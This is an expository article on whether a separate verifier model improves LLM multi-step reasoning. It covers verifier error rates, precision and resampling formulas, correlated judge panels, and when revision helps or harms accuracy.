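# Does a separate verifier model improve multi-step reasoning?

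## One model reasoning alone, and a generator with a checker

Large language models solve many problems by writing out intermediate steps before answering. One wrong step usually makes the later steps wrong too, so developers have tried adding a second model, a verifier, which reads the first model's work and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. In some experiments the verifier raises accuracy. In others it doubles the computation without changing any answers, and sometimes its objections lead the first model to abandon a correct answer.

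*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the arrangement with a school math problem. Tim cancels a $60 monthly cable package and subscribes to streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off if he takes both. The bundle therefore costs $16, which brings his streaming total to $26 and his saving to $34. A language model overlooked the word "each" and took the 20% off a single $10 subscription, so it calculated $8 for the bundle and a saving of $42. The rest of its arithmetic was correct.

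Zhang and colleagues gave this solution to two verifiers. One returned only an estimated probability of 0.999 that the solution was correct. The other worked through the solution line by line, arrived at $16 for the bundle and rejected the answer.

Checkers also flag correct steps as wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When the researchers told the same model to find problems with its answer, it multiplied the daily cost of $2.50 by 15, the number of packs, and changed the total to $37.50. The model was checking its own work here, but a second model can make the same kind of error.

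### Terms

The written-out steps are called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt lead a sufficiently large model to write such steps, and that the steps improve its answers. Self-consistency builds on this without a verifier. It samples several chains of thought from one model and returns the answer that most of them reach (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022).

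In a two-model system, the generator produces an answer and the verifier judges it without seeing the correct answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. For a problem *x*, the generator *G* draws a response *r* from a distribution *G*(· | *x*), and the verifier computes *V*(*x*, *r*), which is 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. Other papers call the generator a solver or executor, and the verifier a reviewer or checker.

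In self-verification, the same model generates an answer and checks it, even if the check runs in a new session with no memory of the first. An external verifier is a model with different weights. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) divides external verifiers into models from the generator's own family, such as another size of Llama 3, and models from a different family.

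A model reasoning alone is an imperfect baseline for measuring what a verifier adds, because newer models may already check some of their own work. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, a keyword search doesn't show whether such a phrase marks a useful check or is just a verbal habit.

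### Kinds of verifier

The two verifiers in Tim's case differ in what they produce. A scoring verifier is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned as a classifier: it takes a problem and a solution and returns a number between 0 and 1. A reasoning verifier writes a chain of thought about the solution before its verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to finish with "Yes" or "No" and took the probability of "Yes" as the score. Since one check can itself contain a mistake, they sampled *K* checks, normally 32, and averaged:

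score(*x*, *y*) = (1/*K*) Σ *p*("Yes" | *x*, *y*, *v*ᵢ)

where *y* is the solution and *v*ᵢ is the *i*-th written check. For Tim's $42 the average was 0.0015. The price is 32 written checks for every solution.

Verifiers also differ in what they judge. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) labelled training solutions by the final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. A step-level verifier judges each line. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, then asked verifiers to mark every step, judge the whole solution, or find the first error. Judging steps and judging whole solutions can give very different results for the same work. More than half of the steps Claude Sonnet 4 wrote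 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

The main distinction in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is between verifiers that predict correctness, as all of these do, and program checks, which compute some property. Huang and colleagues consider running code a perfect verifier when unit tests fully specify what the code should do. Mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, a formal language in which a computer confirms every inference. The final check in the theorem-proving system *Ax-Prover* (2025) accepts a proof only if the Lean file compiles without errors and contains no placeholder for a missing argument.

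Program checks depend on a correct specification. Lean certifies the statement in the file, which may not be the theorem its author meant. To catch such mismatches, *Beyond the Library* (2026) adds a model judge that translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares it with the original. Checks written by models can also reject every test case on their task, whether correct or not. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written checks, these accounted for 87.9 to 96.0% of the cases in which a model's checks rejected correct work.

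### Three uses of a verdict

A system can use verdicts to select among samples. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. In a variant called rejection sampling, the generator keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one; Lu and colleagues allowed ten attempts. Both methods depend on coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, because the verifier can only choose from answers the generator has produced.

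A verifier can also send a rejected answer back to the generator for revision. In Tanveer's experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), the verifier wrote a critique of each solution it rejected, and the generator received both the solution and the critique and revised once. A revision can repair a wrong answer, make a right one wrong, replace one wrong answer with another (a miscorrection) or leave the answer unchanged. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Rethlas, a system for research mathematics that repeats this exchange until the proof passes verification. A second system then translates the proof into Lean and fills any gaps.

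The remaining use of a verifier is to approve each step before the next one builds on it. Danus, another mathematical system, adds intermediate claims to a shared store after a language model reviews them. *Turing Agent* (2026) notes that this review is not formal proof checking, so a false claim can enter the store and later work can rest on it. Judging an unfinished solution also differs from judging a finished one. According to *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), ordinary scoring verifiers may not account for whether a partial solution is heading toward a correct answer.

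### Counting a verifier's mistakes

An answer is correct or wrong, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. Tanveer's experiment provides real counts for the four combinations. The generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems and then reviewed its own answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 34 | 18 |
| Wrong answer | 7 | 41 |

Tanveer also gave the same 100 answers to gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. It accepted 51 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones. The usual rates follow by division:

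| Rate | Calculation | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | accepted correct ÷ all correct | 65% | 98% |
| False rejection rate | rejected correct ÷ all correct | 35% | 2% |
| False acceptance rate | accepted wrong ÷ all wrong | 15% | 44% |
| Error recall | rejected wrong ÷ all wrong | 85% | 56% |
| Precision | accepted correct ÷ all accepted | 83% | 71% |
| Verifier gain | precision − generator's accuracy | 31 points | 19 points |

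Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain to measure what filtering adds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that precision is also the ceiling that a single generator's accuracy approaches under endless resampling. Self-review looks better here on both measures because it rejects so many answers, but it also rejects a third of the correct ones. That mostly uses extra compute if the generator can draw another sample, but if every rejection triggers a revision, the revision could make those correct answers wrong. The figures for gpt-oss-20b also need a caveat, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted those as acceptances.

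A verifier's plain accuracy can be nearly meaningless. If nine answers in ten are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives credit only for performance above such a trivial strategy. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers did mark nearly every step as correct. They report balanced accuracy instead, which averages the true acceptance rate and error recall, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

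Papers differ in which outcome they call "positive". For Lu and colleagues a positive is an acceptance, so a false positive is a wrong answer that was accepted. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) codes errors as 1, the positive label, so a false positive is a false alarm. Cobbe and colleagues use "false positive" for a right answer reached through flawed reasoning. The meaning of "recall" also varies. In Tanveer's paper it is the share of wrong answers rejected, but under Lu and colleagues' convention it would be the share of correct answers accepted. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection", which *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses, avoid the confusion.

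### Mismatch between generator and verifier

A verifier's error rates depend on which generator it checks, so one that does well on one generator's answers may do badly on another's. The reason may be the verifier's and generator's abilities, their training, the evidence each has, or the standard each applies.

How well a verifier works depends on the generator's ability as well as its own. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers and found that verifiers caught a much smaller share of errors from stronger generators, while accepting only a slightly larger share of their correct answers. A verifier that looked adequate may therefore miss a larger share of errors after the generator is upgraded.

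Training matters because similar models tend to miss the same errors. Lu and colleagues found across 37 models that verification helped less as the generator's and verifier's solutions became more alike. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports a similar difficulty. The system first used one model for both jobs in separate calls, and the verifier often missed subtle flaws in proofs that the same model had written. This was observed during development rather than in a controlled test, but it is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding.

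The two models may also see different evidence, either by design or by accident. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, in which the generator keeps its notes and failed approaches between attempts, while the verifier starts fresh and sees only the written proof and the references. This is meant to keep the generator's reasoning from distracting the verifier. In Tanveer's case, a provider's rate limit forced him to cut the solutions to their last 2,000 characters before review, so the verifiers never saw the opening steps on long problems.

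Finally, the models may apply different standards of correctness. Pandit and colleagues count a step as wrong if it lacks sufficient support, even when its conclusion is true. The verifier's prompt in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science, allows the trivial omissions that are normal in published papers. The same proof could fail under the first rule and pass under the second. Changing the wording of a prompt may be enough to shift the standard. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini graded one proof 16 times under each of two prompts. The mean grade was 2.94 under one prompt and 7, the maximum, under the other. A human grader had given the proof 1. One response faulted an inequality for lacking a clear derivation, while another called the argument around it "clear and valid".

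Fact checking has the same difficulty. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two verifiers over 2,000 claims from an AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Without an independent standard, those figures don't show which verifier made more mistakes.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

If a system with a verifier beats a single model, we can credit the verifier only after ruling out the other changes that came with it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many studies had not ruled these out.

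A fair comparison should account for differences in compute, evidence and training data. A verifier adds calls, and a single model could use the same compute to sample more answers and take a vote. Kamoi and colleagues object to experiments in which only the correcting stage may search the web, since the generator could have searched too. In the most extreme case, some early systems used an answer key to decide when to stop revising, so they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A verifier fine-tuned on thousands of labelled solutions also brings in information that an untuned generator lacks.

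Differences between prompts can make revision look more useful than it is, and they are easy to miss. Huang and colleagues re-examined a task in which a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt did not clearly say that all the words had to appear, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing, and revision raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, a newer version of the model covered 81.8% of the words at the first attempt, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

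Even a careful experiment may not separate these factors. Tanveer's design removes one source of noise by giving every verifier the same first answers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared review by the same model in a fresh session with review by other models. Song concedes that changing the model also changed the reviewer's ability, its system instructions and, in some comparisons, whether it saw the original request, so no comparison in the experiment isolates the effect of using a different model.

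### Early history

Trained verifiers for school mathematics date from 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems, and found that using a verifier to choose among 100 samples helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues got a better score without a verifier by giving a much larger model, PaLM 540B, eight worked examples in the prompt. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that labels on final answers worked about as well as labels on steps for getting the answer right, but that getting the reasoning right required step-level feedback or a learned model that imitated it. A larger study in 2023, with 800,000 human labels on individual steps, found a clear advantage for step-level training on harder competition problems. The same year,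 Huang and colleagues reported that the models they tested, which had not been specially trained to correct themselves, could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. GPT-3.5's score on a test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-review. In late 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* described a model trained to find and fix faults in its own proofs, which reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems with large amounts of computation.

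## What an imperfect checker can add

How much a verifier can help depends on how often the generator is right, how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and whether the system revises a rejected answer or samples a new one.

### The precision of accepted answers

In an invented example, a generator answers 60% of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 accepted answers are correct, a precision of about 82%.

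In general, if *p* is the generator's accuracy, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate, then

precision = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Precision exceeds *p* exactly when *t* exceeds *f*. The condition for precision to exceed *p* is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) > *p*. Dividing both sides by *p* and multiplying by the denominator gives *t* > *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Subtracting *tp* leaves *t*(1 − *p*) > *f*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *t* > *f* for any generator that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

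A verifier therefore doesn't have to be good to help a little. One that accepts 55% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would raise precision from 60% to 62%. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula from Bayes' rule in *ROC-n-reroll* and note that if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, precision stays at *p* however many answers the verifier rejects.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds: filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*. The generator above starts with odds of 1.5 to 1, and the verifier triples them to 4.5 to 1, which is again 82%. In this example, false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Halving the false acceptance rate to 15% would double the odds and raise precision to 90%, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 83%. The verifier gain, which Lu and colleagues measured across many pairs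 of models, is 22 points in the original example.

### What more samples add

Precision describes only the answers that get through. To find how often a system ends up with a correct answer, we also need the chance that anything gets through at all. Srinivasan Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for a system that draws *N* answers, has the verifier judge each one, and submits an accepted answer at random. If the verifier rejects everything, the system submits nothing and the attempt counts as a failure. Then

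success = precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Here *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one answer, so (1 − *s*)^*N* is the chance that it rejects all *N*. In the example *s* is 0.66:

| Samples | At least one is correct | Verifier accepts at least one | System submits a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| 2 | 84% | 88% | 72% |
| 3 | 94% | 96% | 79% |
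| 5 | 99% | over 99% | 81% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 82% |

Coverage climbs towards 100%, but success stops at the verifier's precision. After about five samples, further ones are almost worthless.

With a single sample, the system does worse than the generator alone, because the verifier rejects six correct answers in every hundred and there is no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which software agents fix issues from real code repositories. With one attempt per issue, submitting only the patches that a language-model verifier scored above 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

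That comparison counts no answer as a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues instead kept the last attempt when the verifier had accepted nothing. Under their rule, one sample in the invented example gives 60%, the same as no verifier, and two give about 74%. In some applications, though, no answer is better than a wrong one. Checking a single sample and withholding it if the verifier rejects it reduces wrong answers from 40 to 12 per hundred questions, which might well justify losing six correct ones.

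The formula assumes that the samples for a given question are independent. Generators often repeat nearly the same answer, which Iyengar doesn't model, so the formula may be biased, especially for large *N*.

A more common mistake is to put average rates for a whole set of problems into the success formula. On a sample of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. Iyengar calculated 61% from the actual solve rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. An accurate estimate requires applying the formula to each problem separately and then averaging the results.

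### Stricter verifiers

The developer of a scoring verifier must choose how high a score an answer needs. Raising the threshold lowers both *t* and *f*. Suppose that, with a stricter threshold, the verifier in the invented example accepts only 50% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The ratio *t*/*f* rises from 3 to 10, and precision rises from 82% to 94%. But the verifier also rejects more answers, so the system needs about three samples on average to get an acceptance, up from one and a half. With at most two samples, the system succeeds only half the time under the stricter threshold, against 72% under the lenient one. The stricter threshold has the higher success rate once the system can draw six samples.

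The best threshold on SWE-Bench Verified followed the same pattern. Iyengar's planner, which chose among the options, used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Dorner and colleagues proved that performance with few samples is a poor guide to performance with many. The first depends on how the verifier behaves at lenient thresholds, and the second depends on the answers it scores highest. Unless something else is known about the verifier, early results are compatible both with no further improvement and with eventual perfect accuracy. They also showed that best-of-*N* approaches the same limit as resampling with an ever stricter threshold, though resampling uses less compute on average to get there.

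Choosing the highest-scoring answer is not always the most reliable approach. Iyengar tested it with Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the answer with the top Weaver score was correct 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46 to 49% for an answer selected by a single judge call.

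### Why late acceptances are less trustworthy

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) first argued that false acceptances limit resampling, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak model could match a strong model by writing programs until one passed its unit tests. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, as the verifier, then checked the passing programs against much larger sets of hidden tests.

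Many passing programs were wrong. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote code that also rounded every number down to an integer. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers.

Resampling can't remove errors that the tests miss, because the system stops as soon as a program passes. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the share of a weak model's passing programs that are correct, the weak model can never match it through resampling. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

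They also found that the chance of a false acceptance rises with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is a fresh draw. This happens because the system solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so a task that has already produced several failures is probably a hard one.

Their theoretical model illustrates this with values for Llama 3.1 8B, which solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. Easy tasks make up 58% of the set. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the program is correct 58% of the time, and if it comes on the third, 42% of the time.

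Whether that makes extra attempts harmful depends on the penalty for a wrong program. In Iyengar's formula, more samples never reduce success, because a wrong submission counts no worse than none. Stroebl and colleagues did penalize each wrong program. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, even with free compute. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the task at all.

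*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar trend in mathematics. Human experts re-marked answers that a verifier had accepted and found that false acceptances were more common on problems that had needed more attempts. Language-model judges doing the same re-marking underestimated the errors.

### Do stronger generators fool verifiers more?

Stroebl and colleagues concluded that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar, using their released data, found that false positives rise with the generator's ability. The results are compatible because they use "false positive" differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the false acceptance rate as defined here.

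The share of wrong programs that passed the tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, and it rose closely with the generator's ability across 17 models. A stronger model's mistakes are presumably subtler, but it also makes far fewer of them. Suppose a weak generator is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong one is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If the tests accept every correct program, precision (the share of passing programs that are correct) is 88% for the weak generator and 97% for the strong one.

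Iyengar also showed that the effect is partly avoidable when the verifier returns a score. For 16 of 19 scoring models, wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The scoring models had been giving the stronger generator higher scores for correct and wrong answers alike. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who upgrades the generator has to measure the tests' error rates again and perhaps write better tests.

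### When more judges lower precision

Taking a majority vote among several verifiers, usually called judges in this setting, can reduce false acceptances, but the benefit is limited because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent and each judge accepted a wrong answer less than half the time, the majority's false acceptance rate would fall towards zero as the panel grew.

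An example from Iyengar's proof shows how voting can then backfire. Suppose 60% of wrong answers are persuasive, and each judge accepts a persuasive one with probability 75%. The other 40% are obviously wrong, and each judge accepts one with probability 5%. On average, a judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. Voting raises this rate even though it is below half. A majority of three accepts about 51%, and a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts every persuasive answer. Suppose also that all judges accept the same 90% of correct answers and reject the rest, so voting doesn't affect which correct answers are accepted. If the generator is right 40% of the time, precision falls from 56% with one judge to 54% with three and 50% with a very large panel.

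A higher false acceptance rate is not enough by itself to cause harm, since voting may also rescue correct answers. If each judge accepted every correct answer with probability 60%, a large panel would accept them all, and precision would rise from 46% to 53% despite the extra false acceptances. The exact condition compares the two effects. Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of *k* judges accepts. Asking *k* judges instead of one lowers the limit on precision exactly when

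*F*ₖ / *F*₁ > *T*ₖ / *T*₁

Voting lowers precision when it multiplies the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate. This follows from the odds rule, because precision depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

Iyengar tested the condition using existing verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, comparing the verdict from one call with the majority verdict from nine calls. Each call went to a judge chosen at random.

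| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Effect on the precision limit | lower on 61% of problems | higher on 86% of problems |
| Average precision limit, one call and nine | about 72% for both | 57% and 64% |
| Change in success | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same wrong answer in a third of the 11,015 cases, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the panel makes. The pooled figures narrowly meet the condition for harm, but the measured effect on success was close to zero, so the eight extra calls per answer were wasted. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less and the extra calls helped, especially when there were many answers to choose from.

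Two studies of judge panels estimate how much independent evidence the votes contain. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is *φ*, a panel of *k* judges is worth

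*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent ones. With *φ* at 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent judges would have produced less than one such item. The panel scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

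*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten open-weight judges, which makes the panel worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. Neither study had models check multi-step solutions, and people often disagree on the items Kohli used, so the exact figures may not carry over. The results still limit how much benefit to expect from using a verifier from another family. Its errors may overlap less with the generator's, as Lu and colleagues found, but they are far from independent.

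### Choosing how much to verify

At a fixed budget, every judge call also takes the place of an attempt at the problem. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT to balance the two. It uses a pilot set of problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 sampled answers each, to estimate how often the generators succeed, how often the verifier errs and how strongly the verifier's errors are correlated. It then uses the success formula to compare the available combinations of generators, samples, judge calls and thresholds.

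Iyengar calibrated the planner on half of the problems and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how far three policies fell short of the best choice in hindsight, in percentage points, when a judge call cost as much as a new answer:

| Policy | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

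In the GPQA column, nine verifier calls per answer did better than one when the number of answers was the same. But an answer with nine calls takes five times as much compute as an answer with one, and at a fixed compute budget, always using nine calls did worse than always using one.

Always using the strongest generator lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from it. Across all the settings, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice, while every fixed policy lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

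Accounting for correlations between errors explains part of SPLIT's advantage. A version that assumed independent errors fell short by 1.69 points on MATH, compared with 0.54 for the full version. Average judge error rates were also misleading because judges tend to do worse on certain problems. A forecast that ignored this predicted a gain of 10 points from nine judge calls on GPQA with 64 samples, but the real gain was 4.8.

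SPLIT is better at ranking options than at predicting success. On one set of programming problems, its worst forecasts were off by 3 to 9 points on average, but most of the error was the same for every option and hardly affected which one it chose. It also needs labelled problems that resemble the ones it will be used on. Part of its benefit therefore comes from new information about the task, which a developer could also use to improve a single model's prompt.

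### When revision helps and when it hurts

Revision changes accuracy by the share of answers it repairs minus the share it damages:

change = (1 − *p*) × error recall × repair rate − *p* × false rejection rate × damage rate

The repair rate is the share of rejected wrong answers that become correct, and the damage rate is the share of rejected correct answers that become wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula for models that revise only when their confidence is low.

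Suppose a verifier rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and a revision has a 50% chance of repairing a wrong answer and a 50% chance of damaging a correct one. These numbers are again invented. Here is what happens on 2,000 problems with two different generators:

| | Generator right 50% of the time | Generator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 100 |
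| of which rejected | 600 | 60 |
| of which repaired | 300 | 30 |
| Correct answers | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| of which rejected | 100 | 190 |
| of which damaged | 50 | 95 |
| Net change | +250 (12.5 points) | −65 (about 3 points) |

The verifier and the revisions are equally good in both columns. The better generator loses because it has few wrong answers to repair and many correct ones to damage. Gains and losses balance when

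*p* / (1 − *p*) = (error recall × repair rate) / (false rejection rate × damage rate)

The right side is 0.30 / 0.05, or 6, so revision breaks even at an accuracy of 6/7, about 86%. If the system had no verifier and revised every answer, the right side would be 1, and revision would do harm above 50% accuracy. Under these assumptions, the whole difference comes from the verifier's ability to pick out the answers that need revision.

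The requirement gets stricter as the generator's accuracy rises. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, compares the share of all wrong answers that revision corrects with the share of all correct answers that it makes wrong. For revision to raise accuracy, the first share must be more than 3 times the second at 75% accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95% accuracy, a revision step that makes 6% of correct answers wrong therefore can't help, even if it corrects every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A revision step that helped an older generator may reduce accuracy after an upgrade.

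Reitich applied this accounting to a result from Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 school math problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own work. It had nine wrong answers to fix, so between 8 and 17 correct answers must have become wrong. In another version of the experiment, an answer key prevented correct answers from being changed to wrong ones. The score rose to 195, so GPT-4 must have fixed exactly four answers.

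A verifier needs different strengths for selection and revision. Selection depends on the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate, and revision depends on error recall divided by the false rejection rate. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, these ratios ranked the two verifiers in opposite orders. Self-review had the higher ratio for selection (4.5, against 2.2 for gpt-oss-20b), but gpt-oss-20b had the higher ratio for revision (29, against 2.5). The exact size of the 29 is unreliable because it is based on a single false rejection, and counting unreadable reviews as acceptances may have inflated it. Still, the ranking matches the revision results, in which gpt-oss-20b's reviews produced twice the improvement of self-review and made no correct answers wrong.

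Running more rounds doesn't escape the break-even point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the chances of repair and damage stay the same in every round, accuracy converges to

chance of repair / (chance of repair + chance of damage)

With the invented rates, this is 0.30 / 0.35, the same 86%. A generator that starts at 50% rises to 62.5% after one round and about 71% after two. One that starts at 95% falls to about 92% and then 90%. In practice, the rates probably change between rounds, since the problems still wrong after one revision are likely to be harder.

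The type of question also affects the damage rate. Chen and colleagues point out that replacing a correct answer at random almost always makes it wrong on an open question, while on a four-option question a random choice picks the correct option again a quarter of the time. They also warn that apparent repairs may have nothing to do with reasoning. Sometimes the scoring program can't find an answer in the model's first output, perhaps because the model ran out of tokens, but finds one after the revision. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable answers were common, these formatting effects outweighed real changes of answer.

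These rates depend on which models are paired. Reitich had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. The experiment did not test verification, but it shows how strongly the effect of a second model depends on which model is helping. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama 3.2's solutions, as it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 correct ones to wrong. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read Mistral's solutions, with 32 answers corrected and 114 made wrong.

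Extra material can do harm even when the model starts from its own correct solution. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its programs that had already passed their tests and broke 28. When it also received material written by Mistral, it broke 100.

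## Why dividing the reasoning between models can lose information

When two models share a problem, at least one works from text that the other wrote. If that text leaves out an important fact, the receiving model has to reason without it. Tran and Kiela (2026) generalize this point in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, arguing that one model should do at least as well as several. Their argument is valid, but its premises often don't hold for a generator and a verifier.

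### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela compare a single model with a system of several models that pass messages to one another. Each has the same thinking-token budget, which is the total number of tokens it may spend on intermediate reasoning. Let *C* be everything the single model can read: the question, any documents and its own reasoning so far. Let *M* be the messages in the multi-model system, and *Y* the correct answer.

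The argument assumes that the system computes *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness, and from nothing else. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I*(*Y*; *X*) is the average amount by which reading *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Summarizing or analysing a text can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a small example. A customer orders a part with one of two connector types, and the warehouse delivers a part with either type. The two types are equally likely in each record, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. A model that reads both records can determine whether the connectors match. Suppose instead that one model reads the order, another reads the delivery record, and each reports only the probability of a match. Both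 report 50% whatever they have read. Whether the connectors match is one bit of information, since both answers are equally likely. The two records together contain that bit, but the two reports contain none of it, so further reasoning about the reports can't recover it.

Chu and Shen's experiment used orders that also specified capacity and temperature. Combining the models' probability reports with a standard Bayesian rule gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. A final model that received the specifications themselves was right in all 60.

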